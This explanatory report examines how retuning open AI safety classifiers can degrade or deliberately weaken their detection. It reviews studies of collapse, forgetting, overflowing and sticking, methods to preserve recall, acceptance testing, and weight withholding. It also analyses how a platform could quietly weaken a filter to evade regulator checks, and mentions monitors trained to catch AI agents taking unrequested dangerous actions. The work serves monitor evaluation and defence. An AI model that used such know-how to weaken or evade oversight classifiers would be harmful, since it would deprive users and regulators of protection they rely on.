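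That finding also weakens a second result from Hossain and colleagues. They used Llama Guard to classify WildGuard's outputs on four sets of harmful prompts, and the share classified as harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the Alpaca training. The rise may only mean that WildGuard got better at writing answers, or that it produced odd text that Llama Guard misclassified.

Granite Guardian's 100% ambiguous output could have three causes, each with different signs. If the model had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, it should still output labels, but the wrong ones. If it had lost only the output format, it should produce fluent prose, and harmful and harmless prompts should still form separate clusters in its internal representations. WildGuard looks somewhat like this second case, since its Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell. If the checkpoint was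 broken, for example by a numerical fault, the output should be nonsense and the internal measures should all fail together.

Granite Guardian fits the last description best. Hossain and colleagues describe its outputs as incoherent and off-topic. Its CKA of zero means that the model lost every relation between prompts, including differences of subject unrelated to safety. If the last layer produced zeros for every prompt, the formulas would give zero for the distance, the Fisher score and the similarity to the original, as the table shows. The 77% would then be the share of the original activations that lay along the 32 chosen directions, and would not show where training had pushed the model.

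Such a complete collapse would also be surprising after 188 small updates. Fraser and colleagues used a similar recipe, with the same learning rate and Alpaca among their datasets. Their models still gave substantive answers after more than 1,100 updates. The published figures are also not entirely consistent. A diagram of Granite Guardian's clusters gives the distance as 20.39 before training and 0.04 after, but the results table gives 12.19 and 0.00.

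FW-SSR, the researchers' own protective training method, kept Granite Guardian's refusal rate at 75% on the same data, which is evidence against a simple fault. The test software can't have been generally broken, though one training run could still have gone wrong. Anyone with the two checkpoints could settle most of this in an afternoon. They would run both in Granite Guardian's own template on labelled messages, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and repeat the training with a few other seeds.

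This experiment is not enough to establish the specialisation hypothesis. Hossain and colleagues infer largely from Granite Guardian's collapse that its knowledge was concentrated, so the collapse cannot also confirm the explanation. WildGuard had the highest Fisher score of the three before training but did not collapse. Granite Guardian was also by far the smallest model. Hossain and colleagues compare its 85-point fall with a drop of about 55 points in chatbots, a figure they credit to Qi and colleagues. But Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers instead of searching for refusals. The hypothesis may still be true. Testing it would require measuring concentration in a dozen classifiers first and then seeing which ones fail.

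### Retuning on relabelled messages

Mo and colleagues' experiment was closer to what a real retuner does. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, combines nine datasets under one list of 15 harm categories. They trained eight existing classifiers on most of the messages from seven of the datasets and tested them on the rest. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 88.2%. The eight classifiers started between 45% and 77%, and all finished between 87% and 89%.

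So ordinary retuning does not generally wreck a classifier. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning the new categories and labels, which would explain why eight different models had such similar results. Regressions are still possible, since the original Llama Guard may have judged some of the remaining 11.8% correctly.

The researchers held back the other two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test set, to test four of the retuned classifiers on unfamiliar sources. They did not run the untuned classifiers on either dataset, but the Qwen Team tested those on both, using the datasets' original labels.

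| F1 on harmful messages | Familiar sources, untuned | Familiar sources, retuned | Held-out sources, retuned | ToxicChat / OpenAI set, untuned (Qwen Team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% / 79.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.6% | 90.9% | 65.6% | 69.4% / 82.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 79.0% | 91.4% | 46.4% | 69.5% / 68.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.2% | 91.3% | 36.9% | 68.9% / 68.8% |

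The last column shows Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, which counts "controversial" as harmful. In the loose setting, both sizes score above 80% on each set.

Qwen3Guard 8B's fall from 91.3% to 36.9% looks dreadful, but some of it is arithmetic. Harmful messages are rarer in the held-out sources, which lowers F1. Accuracy and F1 together reveal how much rarer. The retuned model was wrong on 18.55% of the held-out messages, and the share that it correctly flagged as harmful follows from

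F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)) = 0.369 × 0.1855 / (2 × 0.631) ≈ 5.4%

The same calculation for ShieldGemma gives 15.4%, so at least 15.4% of the messages were harmful. At most 24% were, because Qwen3Guard's correct flags and all its errors add up to no more than that. Qwen3Guard's recall was therefore between 23% and 35%, compared with at least 84% on familiar sources. If its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same as on familiar sources, the lower share of harmful messages alone would have reduced its F1 to between 60% and 71%. The rest of the drop in F1 reflects worse detection on unfamiliar messages.

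The evidence that retuning caused that differs by model. A pooled F1 always lies between the F1 scores of the two sets that make it up. Llama Guard's 66.1% after retuning is inside its untuned range of 53.8% to 79.5%, so it shows no sign of a loss. ShieldGemma's 65.6% is about four points below its untuned range, which a difference in labelling could easily explain. Qwen3Guard 8B's score is more than 30 points below its untuned range.

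Mo and colleagues had relabelled both datasets, so this is not a matched comparison, and the untuned Qwen3Guard might also have done worse under the new labels. But under those labels it had the best F1 of all the untuned models on the familiar sources, and the retuned Llama Guard and ShieldGemma reached 66% on the same messages where the retuned Qwen3Guard reached 37%. Retuning therefore very probably made Qwen3Guard miss messages that the original would have detected. Running the untuned model on the relabelled messages would show how many.

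Another experiment by Mo and colleagues shows forgetting more directly. They trained Qwen3Guard on five groups of harms in succession, beginning with unsafe actions by AI agents and ending with non-violent misconduct, using only the newest group at each stage. As training went on, models of all three sizes became worse at assigning harmful messages to the right categories. Their alternative, RouteGuard, gives each group its own small model and preserved more of the earlier performance.

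The decline was mainly in naming categories. A classifier that mistakes harassment for fraud may still block the message, but many deployers respond differently depending on the category. A platform might send self-harm messages to a crisis team and fraud messages to an investigator, so a miscategorized message would go to the wrong people.

### Overflowing and sticking

Retuning can also stop a classifier from applying the policy it receives, even though it can still detect harm. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained general-purpose Qwen3 models to answer one question about a conversation by outputting a single token, such as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They used synthetic conversations in which a user asks for help, and in one experiment the question was whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack.

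The trained model also began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the question was only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this overflowing, and the training data explains it. If every harmful example is a cyberattack and every other example is harmless, the rules "flag cyberattacks" and "flag anything harmful" fit the data equally well, and nothing in training favours the narrower one.

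The second failure, which they call sticking, appeared when they made the opposite change. They kept the same kind of conversation but replaced the question with "Is the user French?" The model still answered yes when the conversation involved a cyberattack, though it had answered the new question correctly before training. Because the question never varied during training, the model could learn to answer correctly without using it. Inan and colleagues had varied the list of categories in Llama Guard's training prompts to prevent this.

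In the regression test, overflowing shows up as added false positives on content that the policy allows or that another classifier is supposed to handle. Sticking matters most to deployers who rely on editable policies. If a deployer retunes a classifier under this year's rules and pastes in new rules next year, the classifier may keep enforcing the old ones. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. Martin and Roger's model scored about 85% on a general test of instruction-following both before and after training, because it ignored instructions only when the conversation resembled its training data.

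A classifier's tendency to learn more than the question covers can also be useful. Martin and Roger took the models trained on cyberattacks and tested them on transcripts of AI agents taking dangerous actions that nobody had requested, which the models had never seen. Training on cyberattacks produced 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts would have produced. For instance, if direct training raised a classifier's score from 0.80 to 0.96, training on cyberattacks alone would raise it to 0.92. Less closely related training data gave smaller gains. Rewording the question, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, did not change the results.

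Martin and Roger's models could still give longer answers after training on one-token labels. The training even made them better at spotting dangerous actions when asked to reason first or write a summary. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' model, by contrast, answered everything with a letter. One possible reason is that Martin and Roger's training prompts asked for a single digit and no other text, so the models could learn to give short answers only when instructed to.

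The experiments used general models from one family, so Llama Guard or Granite Guardian might behave differently. Both failures largely disappeared after further training on general instructions, which slightly reduced performance on the original task.

### Which kinds of retuning are dangerous

The worst recorded outcome comes from training a classifier on material that isn't classification. This is a bad idea even if Granite Guardian's collapse was partly a fault in one run, because a deployer's software can hide the damage. Software that blocks a message only when the output begins with "unsafe" will let everything through if the model starts writing essays. A score like ShieldGemma's also hides the failure, because it compares only "Yes" and "No". A model about to write prose might give "Yes" a probability of 0.0002 and "No" 0.0006. The score is then a normal-looking 0.25, and the message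 passes.

The danger of adding harms one group at a time, without repeating the earlier ones, is better established. Mo and colleagues found that the same models got worse at the same task as training went on, the clearest case of forgetting in actual safety classifiers. Training on a single question with fixed wording is risky if the deployer later changes the policy text or widens the range of content the classifier sees, but much less so if both stay the same.

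Broad retuning on mixed, relabelled messages has generally worked well on messages like those in the training set. Results on other messages depend on the model, and Qwen3Guard's score on the held-out sources is reason enough to test every retuned copy on messages from sources not used in its training.

The help desk needs to remove false alarms under a policy that hasn't changed. None of these studies retuned a classifier to do this and then compared it with the original, message by message, on the harms the original caught. The Qwen Team's finding that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive suggests that recall would fall.

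## Ways to adapt a classifier without losing what it could detect

The help desk can stop its toy classifier from flagging "Kill the process" without retraining it, by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. That phrase scores 0.50 and "I'll kill you" scores 0.82, so the first gets through and the second is still blocked. The weights stay the same, so moving the threshold back restores every old decision. But any real threat that scores between 0.5 and 0.6 now also gets through.

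Adjusting a classifier's threshold can't make it apply a new rule or handle a new language. Methods that can do more also preserve less of the original classifier.

### Thresholds and written policies

If a classifier gives each kind of harm its own score, the operator can raise one threshold and leave the rest alone. According to Ponak and colleagues, PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, scores each of several categories from 0 to 1 in one pass, fast enough for live chat. The operator has to choose the thresholds using its own messages. According to *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), Zentropi's announcement of the newest CoPE model, platforms' data differ too much for any one calibration to suit them all.

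If the rules have changed, the operator can instead rewrite the policy text for a classifier that accepts one, such as ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE. A smaller version of PolicyLM takes category names with short rules, according to *PolicyLM-1B*, a product page from the hosting company Baseten. Editing the text causes no forgetting, but it works only if the classifier applies the new text rather than the definition of harm it learned in training.

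Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a classifier follows the policy it is given. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta trained and tested each Llama Guard model within one list of harms. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the 120-billion-parameter model an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, each about 2.5 points above the general model it came from. But each test set has only one set of labels, so a classifier that ignored the supplied policy could still score well. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image classifiers follow the policy by keeping the image the same, changing the policy so that the correct answer flips, and checking whether the classifier's answer flips too.

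CoPE's developers trained it on texts whose correct label depends on the policy. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some harms they then made small edits, such as dropping one protected group from a hate speech rule, which gave 15 to 25 policies. They labelled the same texts under every policy, so one post could be a violation in one training example and allowed in another. The model can get both right only by using the policy text.

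*CoPE* reports an F1 of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment on policies and posts held back from training, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o. On Ethos, a public hate speech test set, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84% and Llama Guard 3 reached 83%, so CoPE's lead mostly disappears on data that its developers didn't label. The held-back policies were variants of the training policies, so the results are good evidence that an operator can tighten or loosen a familiar rule, but little evidence of how the model would handle a new one, such as a rule against cheating in games. Zentropi reports that on its own benchmark, CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766 for following policies, up from 0.634 for its previous text model. A written policy also won't help the operator in Jakarta much, because ROOST warns that Zentropi's classifiers do much worse outside US English.

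*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each, all written by language models. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the third uses invented terminology to express rules of the same kinds. The tested model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke, about six on average.

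| Exactly right lists | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard (8B), one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard (8B), one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

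An exact match is a harsh standard. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right in only about 37% of cases. An operator that only needs to know whether to block a message can tolerate some of those errors.

The fall to 2.0% is more worrying, because real policies contain many exceptions. The same model reached 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, with the context relevant to it. So it can apply most of the rules, but not all of them at once. Asking about each rule separately takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one, and OpenAI already says the model takes a lot of time and computing power.

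New policy text can also change decisions it shouldn't affect. Zentropi reports that when an operator puts several questions in one prompt, the verdict on one policy influences the verdict on another. An edited policy therefore needs testing just as new weights do, although the operator can undo the edit in a minute.

### A memory of corrected mistakes

Operators often discover flaws in their policy only when users complain. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier fixed and turns those complaints into written rules. At the end of each day, a larger language model reviews the reported mistakes and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". For example, one rule was that even professionals in confidential roles may share public information. When a new message arrives, the software adds a few of the most similar rules to the classifier's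 prompt. If it finds none, the classifier works as before.

Broad rules fail where similar cases need different labels. The software therefore groups similar past cases, and when a group contains both labels, it writes narrower rules for telling that group's cases apart. For example, mentioning that a friend attended a public lecture may be fine if it was an ordinary talk but not if it was a fringe event.

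A broad rule must also pass an evidence gate before it enters the prompt. The software counts the reports that support the rule, s, and those that contradict it, c. It treats the rule's unknown accuracy as following a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and takes the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. The rule passes if this value is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, the value is

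0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

which is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it. A gate based on plain accuracy would give a rule 100% after a single report.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day. They gave the system the right answer only for requests it had misjudged, and in some runs they made a fifth of those answers wrong. Each score below is the average of the F1 for "allow" and the F1 for "refuse" on separate test cases.

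| | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports were correct, removing the local rules hurt LiSA most, lowering its score to 0.931, while removing the gate made almost no difference. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, removing the gate lowered the score to 0.854.

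The gate lets through more rules than it appears to, because a new rule's first counts come from all of that day's reports. An "allow" rule about lectures gets support from every report whose right answer was "allow", whatever its subject. If the first day's only reports were five wrongly refused requests, every new "allow" rule would pass at once.

The simulation was also easier than real use because the system learned about every mistake it made. Real users complain when a classifier blocks them, but someone who wanted instructions for a bomb won't report that the classifier let them through, so real reports would tend to produce "allow" rules. Kim and colleagues also used general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. An open safety classifier that keeps applying its training policy might ignore the added rules.

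### A separate expert for each kind of harm

Rules in a prompt can't make a classifier recognise a harm it has no ability to detect. Someone has to train a model to detect it, but this can be a new model that works alongside the old ones.

RouteGuard, from Mo and colleagues, has five experts, each a small Qwen3Guard model retuned on one group of harms: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct or social risks. A router, also a retuned Qwen3Guard, selects which experts check a conversation. If it selects none, the conversation passes as safe. Otherwise, each selected expert outputs the categories in its group that the conversation violates, or "none", and the system reports all the violated categories.

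On GuardZoo's familiar sources, the best version averaged an F1 of 71.0% across the harm categories, compared with 70.5% for a single eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard retuned on everything. The small agent-safety expert scored 94% on its own categories, 11 points above the single large model, but the social-risks expert scored 71%, more than three points below the large model. On unfamiliar sources, RouteGuard's F1 for detecting harmful messages was 66.3%, far above the single Qwen3Guard's 36.9% but close to the 66.1% of a retuned Llama Guard 3. Choosing a different classifier would therefore have improved plain detection about as much.

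When a new kind of harm appears, the developer trains a new expert, leaves the old ones frozen, and updates the router on a 20% sample from all the groups. Freezing the old experts preserves what they can detect, but the router can stop sending them messages. When Mo and colleagues kept the same experts and tried four other kinds of router, F1 on harmful messages fell from 91% to between 71% and 82%.

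The router's 20% sample may explain much of why RouteGuard forgot less than the single classifiers, which were trained only on the newest group at each stage. A single classifier trained with the same sample might have done much better.

A deployer can avoid the router by sending every message to both the original classifier and a new expert, and blocking whatever either one flags. Recall on the old harms can't fall, because everything the original flags is still blocked. But the false alarms add up, so if the original flags 2% of harmless messages and the expert flags 1%, together they may flag up to 3%.

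### Penalising changes during training

An extra expert is no use to the help desk, which wants fewer flags. If adjusting the threshold and the policy text doesn't fix its false alarms, the help desk has to change the classifier's weights. Hossain and colleagues designed a training method, FW-SSR (Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization), to prevent collapses like Granite Guardian's. It penalises changes in the classifier's internal response to a fixed set of prompts.

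Before training, the software runs 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original classifier and records the activations at several layers. It subtracts each group's average from that group's activations, then adds to the collection 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, each multiplied by five. Singular value decomposition finds the 32 directions along which this collection varies most, which the researchers call the safety subspace.

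That name overstates what the 32 directions capture, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts dominates only one of them. The other 31 mostly reflect differences among prompts within each class, such as topic. The prompt set also contains repeats, with only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones.

During training, the software runs prompts from this set through both the original and the copy. For each direction j, it measures how far the copy's activations have moved, dⱼ, and computes

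penalty = Σ (wⱼ × dⱼ)²

averaged over the prompts and added up over the layers. The weight wⱼ is larger for directions along which the copy's activations are large, and the software updates it every 50 steps. Hossain and colleagues describe the weights as an approximation to Fisher information, which normally measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change. The size of an activation is only a rough substitute for that.

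The training then minimises

loss on the new task + λ × penalty

where λ, the strength of the penalty, starts at 0.1. Every 20 steps, the software compares the change in the weights that would help the new task with the change that would reduce the penalty. If they conflict, λ rises, and if they agree, it falls. Each adjustment can change λ by at most 2.5%, however. At nine adjustments in about 188 updates, λ would have stayed between 0.08 and 0.125, so the penalty strength was nearly constant. Hossain and colleagues report no run with equal weights and a fixed λ, and these two refinements may have contributed little.

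With FW-SSR, WildGuard refused 20% of the 20 harmful test prompts, compared with 5% after ordinary training and 35% originally. On the larger prompt sets, Llama Guard judged 3.6% of this version's outputs harmful, compared with 9.2% of the original's. Both results have the same weakness as the earlier experiment because they measure what the model writes rather than which messages it flags.

One of the 22 harm categories, physical harm, got worse. The share of outputs judged harmful was zero originally and after ordinary training, but 10% with FW-SSR. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of physical-harm prompts in the set of 80, which is plausible. But results in that part of the table move in steps of 10%, so the category probably had ten prompts and the increase came from one answer. The drops to zero in other categories are just as uncertain, because a model that gives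 harmful output a quarter of the time would still produce none in ten tries about 6% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues give no results for the new task. This omission is more serious, because a penalty strong enough to prevent all change would preserve the original classifier perfectly but keep the model from learning the new task. FW-SSR also needs more computing resources than ordinary training, because the software must keep the original available and run prompts through it throughout training.

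### Mixing in old examples

Putting old examples back into the training data is simpler and doesn't require access to the model's activations, but those examples can be hard to get. A survey table in *CoPE* lists WildGuard's training data as open, but lists only the weights as open for Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma.

A downstream user without the original training data can run the original classifier on their own messages and train on its labels wherever the old and new policies agree. This also preserves the original's mistakes, so a person should check a sample of the labels first.

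General instruction data can reduce overflowing and sticking, but it can also weaken what the model learns from the labels. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 general instructions. Each classification example contributed one token to the training loss, while the instruction answers averaged 4,000 tokens, or 800 million in total. When they shuffled the two together, much of the benefit of the classification training disappeared. Training on the classification examples first and the instructions afterwards preserved it in models of three sizes. Giving the label tokens more weight also worked.

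The order is surprising because later training usually damages what a model learned earlier. A likely reason is that Martin and Roger had each starting model write its own answers to the instructions, so the second stage had little to change. Training on another model's answers might cause more forgetting.

### An acceptance test

None of these methods guarantees that a copy still catches what the original caught. Whoever approves the copy needs a fixed set of labelled messages, sorted by harm category and kept out of training. They decide how much loss to accept before they see any results, then run both versions on the set, each with the prompt and threshold it would have in use. For example, they might approve the copy only if they can rule out a drop in recall of three percentage points or more in each category. They also need a limit on false alarms for harmless messages. Messages whose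 correct label changes under the new policy belong in a separate set, used to check that the copy has learned the new rules.

Suppose the original has 90% recall in one category. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a copy whose recall is really three points lower, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is just as good. If each version gets its own random sample of harmful messages, the number needed for each is

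n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.03² ≈ 1,240

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle term adds the random variation of the two recall estimates.

Measuring the difference in recall between a classifier and its retuned copy usually takes fewer harmful messages when both are tested on the same set rather than on separate ones. Messages that both catch or both miss don't affect this difference, and a retuned copy shares most of its source's hits and misses. The number of messages needed therefore depends partly on the share of harmful messages on which the two versions disagree.

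| Share on which they disagree | Harmful messages needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 275 |
| 10% | 690 |
| 18% (errors unrelated) | 1,240 |

The saving disappears if the copy's errors are unrelated to the original's. Even then, the tester needs one set of 1,240 messages instead of two.

If the original catches 630 of 700 harmful messages, and the copy misses 35 of those but catches 28 that the original missed, the copy's recall is one point lower. The standard error of the difference is √(35 + 28) / 700, or about 1.1 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the one-point fall gives an upper limit of about 2.9 points, so the copy narrowly passes. If it had missed ten more of the messages the original caught, the limit would have been 4.4 points and it would have failed. The tester should still read the 35 newly missed messages, because a copy can pass overall while missing every message of one kind.

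Testing many categories makes it harder for a good copy to pass. If a copy as good as the original has an 80% chance of passing in each of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories, and the results are independent, it has a 4% chance of passing in all of them. To raise that to 80%, the tester needs about 2.3 times as many messages per category. If the two versions classify 4% of messages differently, that means 640 harmful messages per category instead of 275, or about 9,000 in total.

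Finding enough harmful examples takes the most work. If a category makes up 0.2% of a platform's messages, a random sample would need about 320,000 messages to include 640 examples. It is easier to use messages that the original classifier flagged and a person confirmed as harmful. Because the original caught all of these, they show what the retuned copy has lost but not what it has gained, so they exaggerate the net fall in detection.

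Three points may also be too large a tolerance for the worst harms, since a drop from 90% to 87% means 30% more missed messages. A tolerance of one point requires nine times as many test messages. A tester who can't collect that many should report the largest drop the test could rule out, because a test on 20 prompts can show "no significant difference" even when the loss is serious.

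## Deliberate weakening

Weakening is a choice, unlike degradation, so a retuner who never tested a copy may have degraded it without weakening it. Whether weakening involves deceit depends on what the retuner tells the people who rely on the classifier.

### Who is misled

Companies sometimes relax their filters openly. Meta publicly announced that it was raising its filters' thresholds, so users, advertisers and regulators could object or leave. OpenAI does something milder. It says it often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Where the new policy allows more content, the resulting decisions are an intended change, not weakening. Relaxing a filter openly can still cause harm, since someone who receives a threat is no better off because the platform announced that it would remove fewer threats.

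In a hidden relaxation, a deployer tells users or regulators that a named classifier is in place while running a version that catches less. Companies do name their classifiers in public. OpenAI, for instance, says it checks uploads to its products with a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection tools. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has weakened it, but the public cannot check the version or the threshold. A deceptive statement can also be literally true. A firm running a badly weakened copy of Llama Guard can say its filter is "based on Llama Guard", and customers who look up the name will find Meta's test results for the original.

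The deployer can also be misled. Someone may publish a weakened copy on a model hub and describe it as faster, or better in Polish. An honest company may then install it, much as companies install tampered software packages. If the publisher says that the copy catches less, the company can decide whether to use it.

### The argument that people could just switch it off

There is a simple argument that tunable weights add little risk:

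1. Anyone who runs a classifier can switch it off.
2. Anyone who can switch it off gains nothing by weakening it.
3. So releasing weights that people can retune adds no danger.

The history of Stable Diffusion supports it. Stability AI released the image generator in August 2022 with a built-in filter that withheld images it classified as sexual. Both ran on the user's own computer, and users soon removed the filter and told others how. They had no reason to weaken it subtly instead, because nobody else was relying on its results. For the next major version, released that November, Stability AI instead removed explicit images from the training data. People whose faces appeared in fake pornography were harmed, but they had not been relying on a filter they wrongly believed was working.

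When an outside party checks a platform's classifier, weakening it has an advantage over switching it off because weakening is harder to detect. Suppose a regulator tests the platform's filter by sending it harmful messages, and the original classifier has 90% recall. If the platform has switched the classifier off, three messages are enough to expose it, because a working classifier would miss all three only once in a thousand tries. If the platform has weakened it to 80% recall, the regulator needs about 70 messages for an 80% chance of noticing, allowing a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest platform.

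A platform that stands to lose a contract or a licence if caught therefore has a reason to prefer weakening. It does better by weakening the classifier than by switching it off if

(q_off − q_weak) × L > G

where q_off and q_weak are the chances of getting caught, L is the loss if that happens, and G is the extra gain from having no filter at all. For someone generating images at home, both chances are practically zero, so switching the filter off is better. For a platform that faces a loss of $1 million and chances of 90% and 20%, weakening is better unless removing the filter completely would bring in another $700,000.

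The first premise is also narrower than it seems. It is about people who run the classifier, so it doesn't cover someone who publishes a weakened copy for others to run. It also doesn't cover an employee who may update the model but needs a manager's approval to turn it off.

A defender of the argument can reply that a dishonest deployer doesn't need tunable weights, because it could raise the original classifier's threshold or ignore most of its flags. It could do the same with a rented classifier that it cannot alter. This reply is mostly right, although retuning gives such a deployer finer control over what gets through.

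The reply works much less well for weakened copies. Without downloadable weights, a forger would have to build a convincing classifier from a general model. This is possible, since Meta made the first Llama Guard with fewer than 14,000 labelled examples, but altering a real classifier is easier and makes the copy's claimed origin believable. If the maker offers no downloads, a copy bearing its name is also suspicious. The risk added by tunable weights therefore falls mostly on deployers who install strangers' copies and the people those deployers are meant to protect. Deployers can avoid most of it by getting the original directly from the releaser.

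### What researchers have counted

The available counts cover chat models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (a repository is a model's page and files) from 1,303 accounts. These made up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face and had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, slightly more than one popular chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

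Five accounts were responsible for 61% of the downloads. The busiest, which appears to belong to one person, hosted 1,593 of the repositories. The number of downloads can exceed the number of users, though, because the same person may download a model again for each new machine.

Sokhansanj also sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. This confirms that many of these models work as labelled, but it can't show how many of the 8,608 do, because the search terms included "roleplay", which might bring in ordinary storytelling models, and the 20 came from a shortlist of models that looked altered.

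The study generally left out classifiers, and its numbers are a poor guide to them. A chat model's refusals are in the same weights as its knowledge, so a user who wants an equally good chatbot without refusals has to find an altered copy. A guard model is a separate program that the user can choose not to run, which is a good reason to expect little demand for classifiers openly labelled as weakened. Sokhansanj also excluded image generators, partly because people alter them and run them at home much more routinely, which also makes them harder to track.

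Searching for labels would miss the copies that matter most here, because a publisher who wants to mislead deployers won't tag a classifier "unsafe". Even for chat models, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how uncensored models are used in cybercrime, calls finding such models at scale the biggest barrier to research. Use is even harder to measure. Developers of open models cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) points out in a report on chat models with their refusals removed.

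A better search for weakened classifiers would run the regression test on every public derivative of a well-known model, regardless of labels. Testing 500 derivatives on 700 harmful messages would take 350,000 short classifications, a modest computing job. This would find copies that had lost recall but would not show whether anyone had intended the loss.

### Telling design from carelessness

Suppose such a search finds a copy whose recall on threats has dropped from 90% to 80%. Any of three explanations could account for this drop. The retuner may have trained the copy on too many harmless messages and never tested it. The retuner may have known about the drop and accepted it to save money. In the earlier example with 100,000 messages, the retuned copy raised 1,585 fewer flags, which saves about 26 hours of work if a reviewer spends a minute on each. Or the retuner may have wanted certain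 threats to get through.

A saving is weak evidence that the retuner weakened the classifier on purpose, because a careless retuner would also benefit from it. A test report from before the launch is much stronger evidence. If it shows 80% recall, the retuner knew that the classifier missed a fifth of the harmful examples in the test. If there is no report, the retuner may have been careless, or may have avoided testing so as not to leave a record.

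The training labels can also help show whether the weakening was deliberate. If annotators wrongly mark 5% of threats as harmless, an auditor should expect about two such errors among 40 threats against a particular politician. Twenty errors would be almost impossible by chance. They could still have an innocent cause if the annotators all misread the same instruction, so the auditor needs the instructions as well as the labels. A cluster of misses in the finished classifier is more ambiguous, since ordinary forgetting can also cause many misses in one category if the new training data left it out.

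If the retuner has kept the data and settings, the auditor can repeat the training, say ten times with different random seeds. If all ten new copies have about 90% recall, the recorded recipe probably didn't produce the published copy, and the retuner has to explain the difference. They may, for example, have uploaded the wrong file by accident. If all ten fall to about 80%, the recipe accounts for the loss, and the auditor still has to find out why the retuner chose it and whether they knew its effect.

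What the retuner does after hearing about the problem may be the most useful evidence of intent. A retuner who made an honest mistake can withdraw the copy or publish the new figures. One who keeps running the copy and advertising 90% recall is choosing to mislead people, even if the original drop was accidental. A hidden relaxation is therefore easier to prove than a malicious design, because the auditor only has to show that the retuner knew what the classifier did and told people something else.

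### Keeping the weights back

A releaser can make weakened copies much harder to produce by never distributing the weights. OpenAI appears to have done this with a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Approved organisations send images to OpenAI's servers through an API and get results back. OpenAI's developer documentation describes this hosted service and offers no download.

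The service is free, but applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (ROOST, 2026) explains that Coop, ROOST's free review software, can do both, so a small organisation doesn't have to buy a system to qualify.

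Restricted access is common for tools of this kind. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers that eligible companies can get a sublicence for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for recognising copies of known abuse images. A classifier, by contrast, is meant to find images that nobody has catalogued yet.

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would find the same 100 while giving reviewers only 520 images to check. Precision would rise from 10% to 19%.

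Among early users, reviewers at the media-generation company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how well the classifier worked at the two companies.

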